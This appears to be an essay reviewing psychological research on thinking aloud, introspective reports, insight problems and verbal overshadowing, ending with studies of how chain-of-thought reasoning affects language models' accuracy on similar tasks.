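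In the largest recent study, *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24 using basic arithmetic. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, for example, a player can divide 8 by 8, subtract the result from 7 and multiply by 4. Another 60 people played without instructions to talk. They solved 53% of their problems and took an average of 118 seconds, compared with 49% and 125 seconds for people thinking aloud on the same problems.

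The difference in speed was statistically reliable, but the four-point difference in accuracy narrowly missed the usual threshold. That difference is close to what the 2011 meta-analysis would suggest. Thinking aloud may therefore reduce accuracy slightly, but a silent group of 60 is too small to confirm it.

Wurgaft and colleagues also checked whether talking changed which problems people found hard. If talking made people play differently, some problems should become relatively easier and others relatively harder. Problem difficulty correlated at 0.79 between people who talked and people who didn't, which is not reliably different from the 0.83 between two groups who both talked. People who talked could still have used different methods that happened to make the same problems hard, but it seems more likely that people played in much the same way whether or not they talked.

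### What slowing down suggests about wordless thought

Ericsson and Simon point out that the effects of talking are a clue to how people do a task. Saying words that a person already has in mind should take no extra time, so someone who slows down while thinking aloud may have been translating thoughts that weren't in words. A think-aloud study could therefore provide evidence against the language claim, even though it records only words.

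The evidence that putting wordless thoughts into words slows people down is mixed. The people who talked about Karpf's printed letters slowed down a lot. In a study by Dansereau and Gregg, the only participant did mental multiplication as fast aloud as in silence. Students in Russo and colleagues' study took 44% longer over anagrams, which are made of letters, and only 7% longer over patterns of shapes. If translation alone caused the delay, the shapes should have slowed them more. Speaking is also slower than thinking, as Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) note, so a delay is weak evidence that someone's thoughts were wordless.

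### What people leave out

A protocol can have gaps even if talking doesn't affect the person's thinking, because some thoughts never reach working memory. In a 1935 study by Rees and Israel, people solved a long series of anagrams that all had their letters rearranged in the same simple way. They came to prefer solutions that fit the arrangement, without reporting that they had noticed it. Ericsson and Simon think people solved these anagrams too automatically to be aware of the steps. When the rearrangement was more complicated, people did notice it.

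Other thoughts do reach working memory, but people don't voice them. Ericsson and Simon report that people tend to stop talking or say less when a task places heavy demands on them, and those are usually the moments that interest researchers most. In another of Dansereau's multiplication studies, two of the faster people came to say only the problem and the intermediate results, and explained that saying everything got in the way of remembering.

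In Wurgaft and colleagues' study, a program checked every 20 seconds whether participants were talking enough and told the quiet ones to say more. Even so, 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings, about a fifth, contained nothing relevant to the game. Some of these people may not have bothered to talk, since they were taking part online for a small payment. Others may have been thinking in ways that were hard to put into words. Wurgaft and colleagues had to drop these recordings, and if wordless thinkers are more likely to fall silent, this makes people's reasoning look more verbal than it is.

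In the recordings the researchers kept, people tried more combinations of numbers on problems they failed to solve than on those they solved, and they used division much less than the other operations. They set themselves an explicit subgoal, such as making a 3 and an 8, in only 9% of attempts. These findings rely on a language model that turned the transcripts into diagrams of each person's search. The model agreed with human coders somewhat less than the coders agreed with each other.

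The 9% figure shows why readers have to be careful about what people leave unsaid. Someone who says "I need a 3 and an 8" almost certainly had that subgoal, but people may also have subgoals they don't mention. Asking everyone whether they had a subgoal wouldn't solve the problem, because people could say yes without remembering one. Ericsson and Simon trust subgoals that people describe unprompted far more than those they confirm when asked.

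Two groups of people can also say similar things but know very different amounts. In Nasvytis and Fan (2026), *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, 189 people thought aloud while they worked on matchstick puzzles, correcting a false equation in Roman numerals by moving one match. Some people got the same kind of puzzle five times in a row, and their chance of solving it rose from about 32% to 75%. The others got a different kind each time and hardly improved.

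Nasvytis and Fan then trained software to tell from people's words which group they were in. For people working on the same puzzle, it did no better than guessing, even though one group had a big advantage. They found one difference using another method. People who kept getting the same kind of puzzle increasingly said what kind it was. The software may have failed to detect this because it had only about 30 attempts at each puzzle to learn from. A person reading the whole transcript might have done better.

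Puzzles like these, which people often seem to solve suddenly, are the most disputed exception to the claim that thinking aloud doesn't impair performance. Nasvytis and Fan had no group that worked silently, so their study can't help settle that dispute.

### What people add when they report later

Researchers can avoid interrupting people by asking for a report afterwards, but people forget quickly. In Russo and colleagues' study, some students worked silently and described their thoughts right after each problem. When they could see only their answers, their reports were much shorter than those of students who had talked as they worked. For the patterns of shapes, they averaged 4.6 statements, compared with 17.7 for those who had talked. For addition, students forgot 82% of the early steps but 30% of the final ones.

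Other students could look at the original problem while they described their thoughts afterward. For addition, they made an average of 13.3 statements, compared with 10.1 for students who had talked while adding. Russo and colleagues suspect that they were redoing the sum and reporting steps they hadn't taken the first time, or didn't remember taking. But the students who talked while adding may also have left steps out, since talking made them worse at adding. Nobody has an independent record of what the students were thinking, so the evidence of fabrication is indirect.

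Delay and vague questions make people's reports of their thinking less reliable. Someone asked how they generally solve a kind of problem may describe how they think people ought to solve it, so Ericsson and Simon put more trust in reports of particular events. This is another reason to prefer Hurlburt's beeper method, which samples particular moments, to a questionnaire about how often people talk to themselves. But Hurlburt's volunteers may still have to recall details in the interview that they didn't note down at the beep.

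### Why people misstate the causes of their behavior

The best-known criticism of verbal reports is about people's explanations of why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices.

One of their examples is an earlier experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, in which people agreed to a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some first took a dummy pill, which the experimenters said would cause a pounding heart and trembling hands, both common reactions to shocks. The experimenters expected these people to blame the pill for their symptoms and put up with stronger shocks, and this group did accept four times as much current. When an experimenter asked why they had taken more than average, a typical answer was that the person had built radios as a teenager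 and might have got used to shocks. Only 3 of the 12 said they had blamed the pill for their symptoms.

In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for them to hold both at once. One solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked around the room and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even when Maier kept asking. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help solve the problem, but all of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging hadn't.

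Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by drawing on general ideas about what causes what. Their answers are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and an outside observer could often give the same answers. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treated Nisbett and Wilson's disagreement with Ericsson and Simon as typical of the polarized debate about introspection.

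The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are paying attention to, what they feel and what they plan, and that they can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon expect to find these same things in working memory. Where the two sides disagree, Ericsson and Simon reply that many of the questions were about things people had never had in mind. The people who took the shocks couldn't remember why they had taken more than another group, because they had never compared themselves with it. In many of the studies, researchers also asked their questions long after the thoughts had left working memory.

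Ericsson and Simon also point out that, in Maier's results, everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. Those who left it out said the idea had come to them all at once, so the hint may have been in working memory only very briefly or not at all.

Ericsson and Simon's reply is convincing about how researchers should collect reports. But they admit that it is partly speculative, because the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed didn't record what people were thinking at the time. Even if the reply is correct, a protocol may not include everything that influenced someone's thinking. The swinging cord helped people find the solution, but someone who truthfully reported every thought they were aware of could still have failed to mention it.

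The same is true of Nisbett and Wilson's most famous experiment, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the position was a cause of the decision but not part of the process of deciding. On this view, the experiment doesn't show that people are bad at observing themselves as they decide. That may be right, but anyone relying on the shoppers' explanations would still have been wrong about why they chose as they did.

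People's views on how thinking aloud affects them call for the same caution. Choi and Arguello (2026), in *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, asked 44 university employees to think aloud for half an hour while searching the web to learn about gut bacteria and health. Afterwards, participants described 21 effects, some contradictory. A few said talking interrupted their thinking, while others said it helped them concentrate. One reported taking the research more seriously to avoid sounding stupid, which resembles Russo and colleagues' explanation of the gambles.

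Nobody in this study worked silently, so it can't show which of these effects were real. People may have noticed their attention wandering, since that tends to reach working memory. They are less likely to know whether they would have learned more in silence, because they didn't try it.

### How far a protocol can be trusted

Most of the studies that found people making false reports questioned them after the task. Ericsson and Simon found only one claim that what people say during a task conflicts with what they do, and it didn't hold up when examined closely. In that study, Verplanck and Oskamp had people sort illustrated cards into two piles and state their rule each time. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put 71.8% of cards in the right pile but stated a correct rule only 48.4% of the time. They seemed to be following a rule they couldn't put into words.

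Dulany and O'Connell showed in 1963 that guessing explains the gap. With two piles, someone who is guessing gets half the cards right. If people knew the rule on 43.6% of trials and guessed on the rest, they would get half of the remaining 56.4% right, for a total of 71.8%. They would then have known the rule on about as many trials as they stated it.

Dulany and O'Connell also found that people placed a card against their own stated rule in 11 of 34,408 trials. But card sorting is an easy case, because the stated rule is a direct instruction for what to do next. In everyday life, what people say to themselves can differ from what they do. Belinda, for example, silently said "Let's go to Burger King" just before she suggested KFC.

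The psychologist Karl Duncker, whom Ericsson and Simon quote, observed that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". If someone multiplying 17 by 45 mutters "315", they very probably had that number in mind. This supports the store claim, because the number has to be kept somewhere until the person adds 450 to it. It is weaker evidence for the language claim, since they may have pictured the digits and put them into words only because a researcher had asked them to talk.

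If the person gives only the answer, 765, they may have done the steps too automatically to notice them, or been too busy to mention them. If a researcher asks about the steps later, the person may report an intermediate result, 315, that they have only just worked out. The most reliable protocols therefore come from people who say their thoughts as they have them, with no prompting except to keep talking.

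## Whether putting thoughts into words harms insight and recognition

Research has found that thinking aloud does little harm. The main possible exception is puzzles that people often solve all at once. In one, a dealer in antique coins is offered a bronze coin with an emperor's head on one side and the date 544 B.C. on the other, but calls the police instead of buying it. The coin must be fake, because nobody living in 544 B.C. could have counted the years back from the birth of Christ.

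Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, used this as an insight problem. By their definition, such a problem is well within an average person's ability but is likely to leave them stuck, not knowing what to do next. If they keep trying, they are likely to see how to continue suddenly, with an "Aha" experience. In another of their problems, a prisoner in a tower has a rope half as long as he needs. He divides it in half, ties the two parts together and escapes. The solution is that he unraveled the rope instead of cutting it across.

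Other problems can be solved step by step. If four suspects each make a statement and only one statement is true, people can find the culprit by testing the suspects one by one, and they can say the result of each test aloud. Schooler and colleagues thought that the decisive step in an insight problem was different because it depends on a memory search that people can't observe. Someone who has to keep talking might then concentrate on the parts of the problem that are easy to talk about, which are usually the wrong ones.

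### Four experiments on talking and insight

In the first experiment, students had six minutes for each of six insight problems, and the experimenters interrupted them after two minutes. One group spent the break writing down how they had been trying to solve the problem, and the other did a crossword. The writers solved fewer problems than the crossword group (35.6% versus 45.8%), even though they had spent the break thinking about the problem.

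The second experiment added a group that worked without a break, to test whether the crossword had helped by giving people a rest. This group solved 51.2% of the problems, compared with 47.5% for the crossword group and 37.3% for the writers, so the crossword hadn't helped and the writing seemed to have done harm.

Both results fit Ericsson and Simon's theory, because the experimenters had asked people to describe their strategies. The third experiment matters most because it avoided such requests. Forty students each worked alone with an experimenter, and half were told to think aloud, saying whatever crossed their minds without planning it. The experimenter prompted them if they were silent for 15 seconds. Ericsson and Simon expect this kind of talk to slow people down at most.

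The students tried three insight problems and three stepwise ones, which about half of people had solved in earlier trials. Talking substantially lowered success on the insight problems and made almost no difference on the stepwise ones. If talking had only used up attention, it should have lowered success on both kinds, since the stepwise problems were at least as hard.

The fourth experiment, with 80 students, found the same pattern. Those who talked did 35 percentage points worse on the insight problems and less than 2 points worse on the stepwise ones. To test whether people who had announced an approach were too embarrassed to drop it, Schooler and colleagues told some students that they might be stuck in the wrong approach and should try another. Talking lowered these students' success by 22 points on insight problems and by 29 points on stepwise ones. Schooler and colleagues hadn't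 predicted the drop on stepwise problems. They suspect that the advice made students look for a trick in ordinary problems, but this is a guess.

The 35-point gap probably overstates the harm on insight problems in general. For the last two experiments, Schooler and colleagues picked the three insight problems on which writing had done the most harm in the first two. They tested new students, so the harm wasn't just a chance result in the earlier groups, but writing might do much less harm on other problems.

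### Studies that found little or no harm

In 2004, Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg tested whether thinking aloud harms insight, using Karl Duncker's candle problem, in which people have to fix a candle to a wall with some matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. The 34 people who thought aloud did about as well as the 18 who worked silently. In 2013, the same researchers found no harm from thinking aloud on a larger set of insight problems. In the transcripts, people solved the problems in various ways, including step by step.

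Fleck and Weisberg thought that Schooler's students had too little practice at thinking aloud. The only practice problem was also stepwise, which may have led students to treat the insight problems the same way. In *Verbalization and problem solving* (2010), Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty pointed out that at least two of the three insight problems in Schooler's later experiments were largely spatial, such as turning a triangle of coins upside down by moving only three, while the stepwise problems were mostly verbal. People who talk about a spatial problem have to put what they are picturing into words, so the harm might come from that step rather than from anything peculiar to insight.

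To separate the two, Gilhooly and colleagues gave 80 students 32 problems, with four minutes for each. Half the problems called for insight, and each half had equal numbers of verbal and spatial problems. Forty students thought aloud, after practice that included insight problems. This table gives the percentage solved, leaving out a few problems that almost everyone or almost no one could do.

| Kind of problem | Silent | Thinking aloud |
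|---|---|---|
| Insight, verbal | 65 | 64 |
| Insight, spatial | 49 | 42 |
| Stepwise, verbal | 54 | 61 |
| Stepwise, spatial | 41 | 35 |

Talking lowered success on 14 of the 16 spatial problems but only 3 of the 16 verbal ones. Whether a problem called for insight made no reliable difference. Most effects on single problems were too small to distinguish from chance, but the overall difference between spatial and verbal problems was reliable.

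This is the strongest evidence against a special effect on insight, because the groups were twice as large as in Schooler's third experiment and each kind of problem had eight examples. Still, students who talked did worse on at least one verbal insight problem. In that problem, water lilies on a lake double in number every day and cover it on day 60, and people have to say when the lake is half covered (day 59). Seventy percent of the silent students got it right, against 48% of those who talked.

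One of the spatial tasks used items from Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles on which thinking aloud had greatly helped older adults in Fox and Charness's experiments. These students did worse when they talked, solving 41% instead of 54%. The direction of the effect can evidently change with the people and the setting.

### Repeating numbers while solving puzzles

If silently talking to oneself also interferes with insight, stopping it should help. In *When distraction helps*, Ball, Marsh and colleagues (2015) tested this with 96 people in four groups. Everyone had seven and a half minutes for each of three spatial insight problems. One group worked in silence, and another thought aloud. A third repeated the numbers one to seven aloud, and the fourth heard a recorded voice repeating them.

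Both groups with the numbers did better than the silent group, the reverse of the usual result in verbal interference experiments. Ball and colleagues concluded that inner speech normally keeps people's attention on unhelpful ideas, and that blocking it lets weaker, more useful associations reach awareness.

Each person contributed three results, and the main analysis treated them as independent, which makes a difference between groups look more certain than it is. Even with that analysis, the advantage of hearing the numbers over silence was only just reliable. The experiment also had no wordless distraction, such as tapping, so perhaps any undemanding activity would have helped.

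The thinking-aloud group was clearly behind the silent group at the halfway point, but by the end it had solved 56% of the problems, compared with 53% for the silent group. Ball and colleagues see the early gap as harm that wears off. It could also be the delay that Ericsson and Simon expect when people translate images into words. Schooler and colleagues had rejected slowness as an explanation because students who solved a problem while talking took no longer than those who solved it in silence. But that comparison leaves out students who ran out of time.

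An earlier experiment found nearly the opposite. Ball and Stevens (2009), in *Evidence for a Verbally-Based Analytic Component to Insight Problem Solving*, gave thirty students word puzzles in which they had to find a word that goes with three others, such as "tree" for "apple", "family" and "house". Each student did 24 puzzles in silence, 24 while repeating numbers and 24 while thinking aloud. Out of 12 hard puzzles, they solved an average of 8.4 in silence, 7.0 while repeating numbers and 10.0 while thinking aloud. On the easy puzzles, they did worse both when repeating numbers and when thinking aloud than in silence.

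People often say that the answers to these puzzles come suddenly, as they do in classic insight problems. But a person can also look for the answer by trying one word after another, and inner speech is well suited to that. Inner speech may have offered little help in the 2015 experiment, where people had to rearrange shapes.

### A large effect in both directions

In *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025) reported a much larger effect of talking. They gave each of 120 students one problem and up to ten minutes to solve it. The insight problem was to make a deer drawn with five lines face another way by moving one line. The stepwise problem was to replace each letter in a sum with a different number so that the arithmetic was correct. This table shows the percentage of students in each group of 30 who solved their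 problem.

| Problem | Silent | Thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Deer (insight) | 57 | 13 |
| Letter sum (stepwise) | 30 | 80 |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be chance, but they are hard to attribute to insight. The deer problem is spatial and the letter sum is not, so the experiment has the same flaw that Gilhooly and colleagues criticized in the 1993 design. It also used only one problem of each kind, so a peculiarity of either one could have produced the result.

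The instructions could also explain much of it. Macchi and colleagues told students to explain the procedure they were using, not just to say whatever came to mind. Asking for explanations had already helped people with the Tower of Hanoi, and a student who has to account for each digit in a sum may well work more carefully. Students could also give up before the ten minutes were over, and it may be easier to abandon a tedious sum in silence than in front of someone waiting for the next sentence.

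Ball and colleagues had used the same deer problem. Performance was generally poor, and their groups did not differ reliably. With 24 people in each group, a gap as large as 57% versus 13% would probably have shown up. Their participants only had to voice their thoughts, not explain them, which again suggests that the request for explanations caused the gap.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once. This table compares their setups and how thinking aloud affected success on insight problems.

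| Study | Insight problems per person | Minutes for each | Effect of thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooler and colleagues, fourth experiment | 3 | 6 | 35 points lower |
| Fleck and Weisberg, 2013 | up to 8 | 10 | No difference |
| Gilhooly and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 1 point lower on verbal problems, 7 on spatial ones |
| Ball and colleagues | 3 | 7.5 | Behind at halfway, 3 points higher at the end |
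| Macchi and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 44 points lower |

Ball and colleagues suggest that talking does harm only when time is short. Their own results and Fleck and Weisberg's fit this suggestion. But Gilhooly and colleagues allowed the least time and found little harm, while Macchi and colleagues allowed ten minutes and found the most harm.

Insistent prompting to talk doesn't explain the pattern either. Schooler, Gilhooly, Macchi and their respective colleagues all reminded people to talk after 15 seconds of silence, but got very different results. Ball and colleagues told people to expect a reminder after only a few seconds, and found no harm by the end.

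What people were told to say may matter more. Schooler's students were told to voice "anything you read, questions you ask yourself and so forth". Gilhooly and colleagues think this may have led them to reread the problem and become more fixed on their first interpretation. They told their own students not to explain anything and to talk as if they were alone. The two largest drops came from studies that used one or three insight problems and gave instructions that departed from Ericsson and Simon's recommendations.

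Together, these results show that thinking aloud doesn't always hurt people on insight problems, and that when it does, the cause may have nothing to do with insight. They can't rule out that insight needs a hidden process. People may solve the same puzzle by sudden insight or by trial and error, so an average over everyone who tried it could easily mix the two. To settle the matter, researchers would need to test many problems of each kind, verbal and spatial, with the same time limit and the same undirected instructions, and find out how each person reached the answer.

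### What might happen before an insight

Psychologists have proposed three explanations of how people get past an impasse. Schooler and colleagues favor what others call the special-process view, in which the decisive step happens outside awareness. They illustrate it with a riddle in which a father dies in a car accident and his son goes to the emergency room, where the doctor says, "This child is my son!" The doctor is the boy's mother. On this view, the idea that doctors can be mothers gradually becomes more active in memory while the person is still thinking about men, and the person notices it only once it is active enough.

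Several findings support this view without relying on the disputed effect of talking. Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe found in 1987 that people could tell when they were close to solving a stepwise problem, but not when they were close to solving an insight problem. Helen Durkin had people think aloud in 1937 and noticed that they usually went quiet just before the answer came. In a 1998 study by Edward Bowden and Mark Jung-Beeman, people who hadn't yet solved a word puzzle read its solution aloud faster than an unrelated word, as if part of the answer were already available to them.

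Weisberg and others defend the "business-as-usual" view, that people solve insight problems by the same conscious, stepwise search they use on other problems. When an approach fails, they look for a different one. Someone stuck on a riddle might check each word for a second meaning. If this view is right, thinking aloud should not hurt performance but repeating numbers should. Ball and Stevens found that pattern on hard word puzzles, but in the 2015 experiment repeating numbers helped.

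Macchi and colleagues propose a third possibility, unconscious analytic thought. They compare insight to what happens when a listener realizes they have misunderstood a remark and looks for a meaning that fits the speaker's intention. This search has a goal and uses limited mental resources, but the person isn't aware of it. On this view, constant talking would harm insight because it is demanding, while repeating a familiar string of numbers would not.

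This idea accounts for more of the results than either rival, but partly because it is flexible. Unless researchers measure how demanding each activity is before they see its effect, they can label it demanding whenever people do badly. The 2025 experiment can't separate this idea from the special-process view, since both predict that talking will make people do worse on the deer problem. Macchi and colleagues cite a study in which people did worse on an insight problem when interrupted by a crossword or Sudoku than when interrupted by easy arithmetic. In Schooler's second experiment, however, a crossword break did no reliable harm.

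### Describing a face

Schooler had reason to expect that words could do harm, because he had found a similar effect in memory. In a 1990 experiment with Tonya Engstler-Schooler, people watched a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber in writing, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who described him picked him out of a photo lineup about 25 percentage points less often. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing. Describing a face draws attention to features that words capture, such as a thin nose or dark hair, and away from what people use to recognize it. Describing a color also made people worse at recognizing it, while describing a spoken statement seemed to help slightly.

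Later studies found a smaller effect on face recognition, about 12 points on average, and even that may have been too high because journals are more likely to publish positive results. *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues, 2014) describes an attempt to measure the effect more accurately. Thirty-one laboratories registered their plans in advance and used the same video, the same lineup and at least 50 people in each condition. Schooler helped write the protocol and supplied the materials.

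By mistake, the protocol had people either describe the robber or list countries and capitals right after the video, then do a crossword for 20 minutes before seeing the lineup. Those who had described him picked him out 4 percentage points less often than those who had made the list. Once the error was found, 22 of the laboratories ran the experiment again in the intended order, with the crossword before the description. The gap was then 16 points.

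Describing a face can make it harder to recognize, and the size of the harm depends heavily on timing. In the second version, people described the face 20 minutes after seeing it and then went straight to the lineup. Changing the order altered both of these intervals at once, so the comparison can't show which one made the difference.

The robbery experiments are much stronger evidence than the insight experiments that words can displace what they capture badly. But they test a simpler ability, since recognizing a face takes a moment and involves no chain of reasoning. They do show that a person can honestly describe what they remember and still leave out most of what would let them recognize the robber.

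### Learning a puzzle without being able to explain it

Reber and Kotovsky (1997), in *Implicit Learning in Problem Solving*, found a similar gap in a multi-step task. A computer screen shows five balls in five boxes, and the player has to get them all out. A ball can move only while its box is open, and moving one ball opens and closes other boxes. The rightmost ball can always move. Any other ball can move only when the ball immediately to its right is in its box and all the balls further right are out. The players don't know this rule.

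The puzzle is easier than it looks, because at almost every point only two moves are possible and one of them undoes the previous move. A player who never undoes the move they just made will finish in 21 moves if they start in the right direction and 41 if they don't. Most people took far longer because they tried to have as many balls out as possible at every stage, and the solution requires putting some back.

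In the first experiment, 80 students solved the puzzle and then wrote down anything that would help someone else solve it. Reber and Kotovsky scored 76 of these reports from 1 (no useful information) to 5 (a complete strategy). None got a 5, and 58 got 2 or less, meaning they contained at most about one somewhat informative remark, such as that the leftmost ball was hard to get out. Yet the students needed fewer moves the second time, so they had learned something. On both attempts, they wandered back and forth and then abruptly finished with about 18 moves in a row without turning back. On the first attempt, their earlier runs of moves without turning back had averaged fewer than five.

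To find out what people had learned, Reber and Kotovsky later put players into the middle of the puzzle and watched what they did. Their first move was right 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing. After that they rarely turned back, whether or not they were going the right way. They seem to have learned either to avoid undoing moves or to follow the pattern in which the balls move. "Don't undo your last move" is easy to put into words, but people who had solved the puzzle didn't rate that advice as any more helpful than people who hadn't tried it yet. They weren't entirely unaware of what they had learned, though, because they did come to favor some accurate descriptions of the solution, such as moving the balls on the right more often.

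Written reports can miss things that people knew at the time but later forgot, so Reber and Kotovsky had five more students talk while they solved the puzzle, giving reasons for their moves. Early on, when they were still making many reversals, all five mentioned avoiding one. By the end of an attempt, when they were moving steadily toward the solution, only one gave this as a reason. The students also stated some partial rules, but none described a strategy that would explain how they finished.

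The study had only five students, and asking them for reasons may have changed how they played. Only two needed fewer moves on the second attempt, so talking may have interfered with their learning. Their transcripts are still a clear counterexample to the readability claim. The students talked throughout, and someone reading along would have learned which balls they found difficult but not what was about to let them finish.

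The store claim has better support. In the first experiment, students worked on the puzzle while remembering up to three letters from a recording, and the letters changed constantly. The more letters they had to remember, the more moves they needed to solve the puzzle the first time, but remembering letters made no difference on the second attempt. Learning the puzzle apparently took up working memory even though it left almost nothing that students could put into words. Reber and Kotovsky didn't compare the letters with a wordless load, such as remembering positions, so we can't tell from this result whether the students needed working memory for words or for something else.

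On the language claim, both the puzzle and the insight problems suggest that the key step can happen without words the person can report. But neither requires people to hold much in memory. The screen showed the players where every ball was, and the prisoner's rope problem needs no further working out once someone thinks of unraveling the rope.

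## Language models tested in the ways people were tested

Describing a face can make people worse at recognizing it, and people can learn a puzzle without being able to say what they learned. Researchers have run similar experiments on language models, with the chain of thought in place of speech. People's and models' scores sometimes change in the same direction, but a person and a model can do equally badly for different reasons. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave people and models the same new word-analogy task and found that misleading similarities in meaning hurt the performance of both. People and models also do better on some reasoning tasks when encouraged to think step by step, but Russin and colleagues say it is unclear whether the gains have similar causes.

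### Tasks on which talking hurts people

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six tasks on which psychologists had found that thinking in words makes people do worse. They expected a chain of thought to hurt models on three of them, where they attributed people's trouble to limits of language that a model would share. They expected no harm on the other three, because people's trouble there seemed to come from something else, such as a small working memory.

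The first task was to learn a hidden grammar, a set of rules for which letter may follow which. The model saw 15 strings that obeyed the rules, then judged whether a new string did too. Half the new strings had one wrong letter. People can often judge such strings correctly without being able to say how, and in some studies they do worse when told to look for rules. In the second task, the model saw a face and picked out the same person from five pictures. Everyone pictured had the same sex, age group, eye color and hair, so a verbal description couldn't tell them apart.

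The third task was to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, with feedback after every guess. One feature pointed to the right label 80% of the time, and each vehicle also had its own color. Someone who memorizes the colors will get every label right, but looking for a general rule leads to repeated mistakes on the exceptions. This table compares direct answers with answers after a chain of thought.

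| Model | Hidden grammar, % right (direct / chain of thought) | Faces, % right (direct / chain of thought) | Passes needed to learn the vehicles (direct / chain of thought) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 / 64 | 64 / 51 | 2.9 / 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71 / 63 | 44 / 30 | 2.4 / 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66 / 68 | 98 / 95 | 2.3 / 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68 / 62 | 66 / 55 | not tested |

Almost every comparison went the way Liu and colleagues expected. Their most quoted figure is a 36-point gap on the hidden grammar task, where GPT-4o answering directly scored 94% on a subset of the problems and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 58%. But these are different models, so the chain of thought may not account for the whole gap.

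The vehicle task gives the best evidence of a cause shared by people and models. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually got all ten vehicles right by the second or third pass. With a chain of thought, it stayed at about eight, the score the 80% rule would give, even though the correct labels from earlier passes were still in its context. In the original experiment, people who had to explain the labels were also drawn to the general rule. The match isn't exact, because people explained the labels after getting feedback, while the models reasoned before each guess.

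On the other tasks, reasoning in words did not affect models the way it affects people. When people have to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true, they become worse at noticing the contradiction. GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of such pairs rose from 53% to 94% when it reasoned first. People judge how far a glass can tilt before it spills better when they imagine tilting it than when they reason in words. The models, choosing among four options, scored between 31% and 42% whether or not they reasoned first.

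The last task was to choose the best of four apartments. In the original experiment, people saw 48 facts for one second each, and made better choices after a distraction than after deliberating. A model has all the facts in its text and doesn't need to remember them. When one apartment was clearly the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it 81% of the time when it answered directly and 95% with a chain of thought.

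Liu and colleagues admit that they may have removed the harm from reasoning by changing the tasks to suit models. They also explain the logic result partly by the models' poor scores without reasoning, which left little room for a drop. Those scores could be known only by testing the models, so this part of their account of the split is more an explanation than a prediction.

### Follow-ups on newer models

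*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on games in which the exceptions were odd rules. Models read transcripts of 10 to 12 moves on a chessboard with invented pieces and had to state how each piece moved. Most got over 90% of the ordinary rules right. On one of the odd rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the corresponding reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were right less than 25% of the time. This looks like the vehicle result, but it again compares different models. The version of R1 tested was also much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

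In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, the psychologists Apsel and Jones (2026) tested a possible explanation for the hidden-grammar result, that a chain of thought makes a model rely less on statistical patterns it has absorbed. If so, reasoning should also weaken stereotypes, which models learn from words that tend to appear together. The models attached a name such as "Ben" or "Julia" to each word in a list about careers and families. A score of 0 means no stereotyping and 1 means complete stereotyping. Turning on reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18, and o3 scored 0.13, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason by default, scored 0.41. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed with reasoning.

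The explanation failed the next test. The word "cause" is neutral, but it mostly appears near words for bad things, such as damage and illness, and people associate it with them. Reasoning did not similarly reduce associations of this kind. Apsel and Jones suspect that only social bias fell because of safety training, since developers train models to avoid stereotypes but have no reason to train away the negative associations of words like "cause".

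More reasoning can move different models in opposite directions. A listener who hears that some of the guests left will usually assume that others stayed, though the sentence is literally true if everyone left. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 read "some" and "or" more literally the more it reasoned, while Claude Opus 4.8 shifted slightly toward the everyday reading.

### Answers that follow the sentence and not the picture

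In the closest recent counterpart to the face experiments, models judge which of two overlapping shapes is in front. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, tested 15 openly available models that accept images and found that short chains of thought often lowered their accuracy. Zhang compares this to verbal overshadowing.

An experimenter can hold a model's words fixed and change what it sees, which isn't possible with a person. Zhang took each model's own written reasoning, removed the conclusion, and swapped the picture for one in which the other shape was in front. If the model still used the picture, its answer should change. On a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the picture and 0 means the picture has no effect, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62 when it answered directly and 8 when it was given its written reasoning. Zhang repeated the test with photographs flipped left to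 right. The average score for seven models fell from 70 without the written reasoning to 3 with it, and the models never used the picture to correct any of the 125 false statements about left and right.

In 57% of the cases where a model answered correctly without reasoning and incorrectly after it, the model had written something false about the picture. In another 24%, it had described the picture correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion. This happened mostly when the question reversed the wording, as when a model wrote that F was in front of K and then denied that K was behind F. The length of the text was not the problem, since meaningless filler of the same length changed the scores of eight models by at most 2.3 points. Showing the picture again after the reasoning recovered less than one point.

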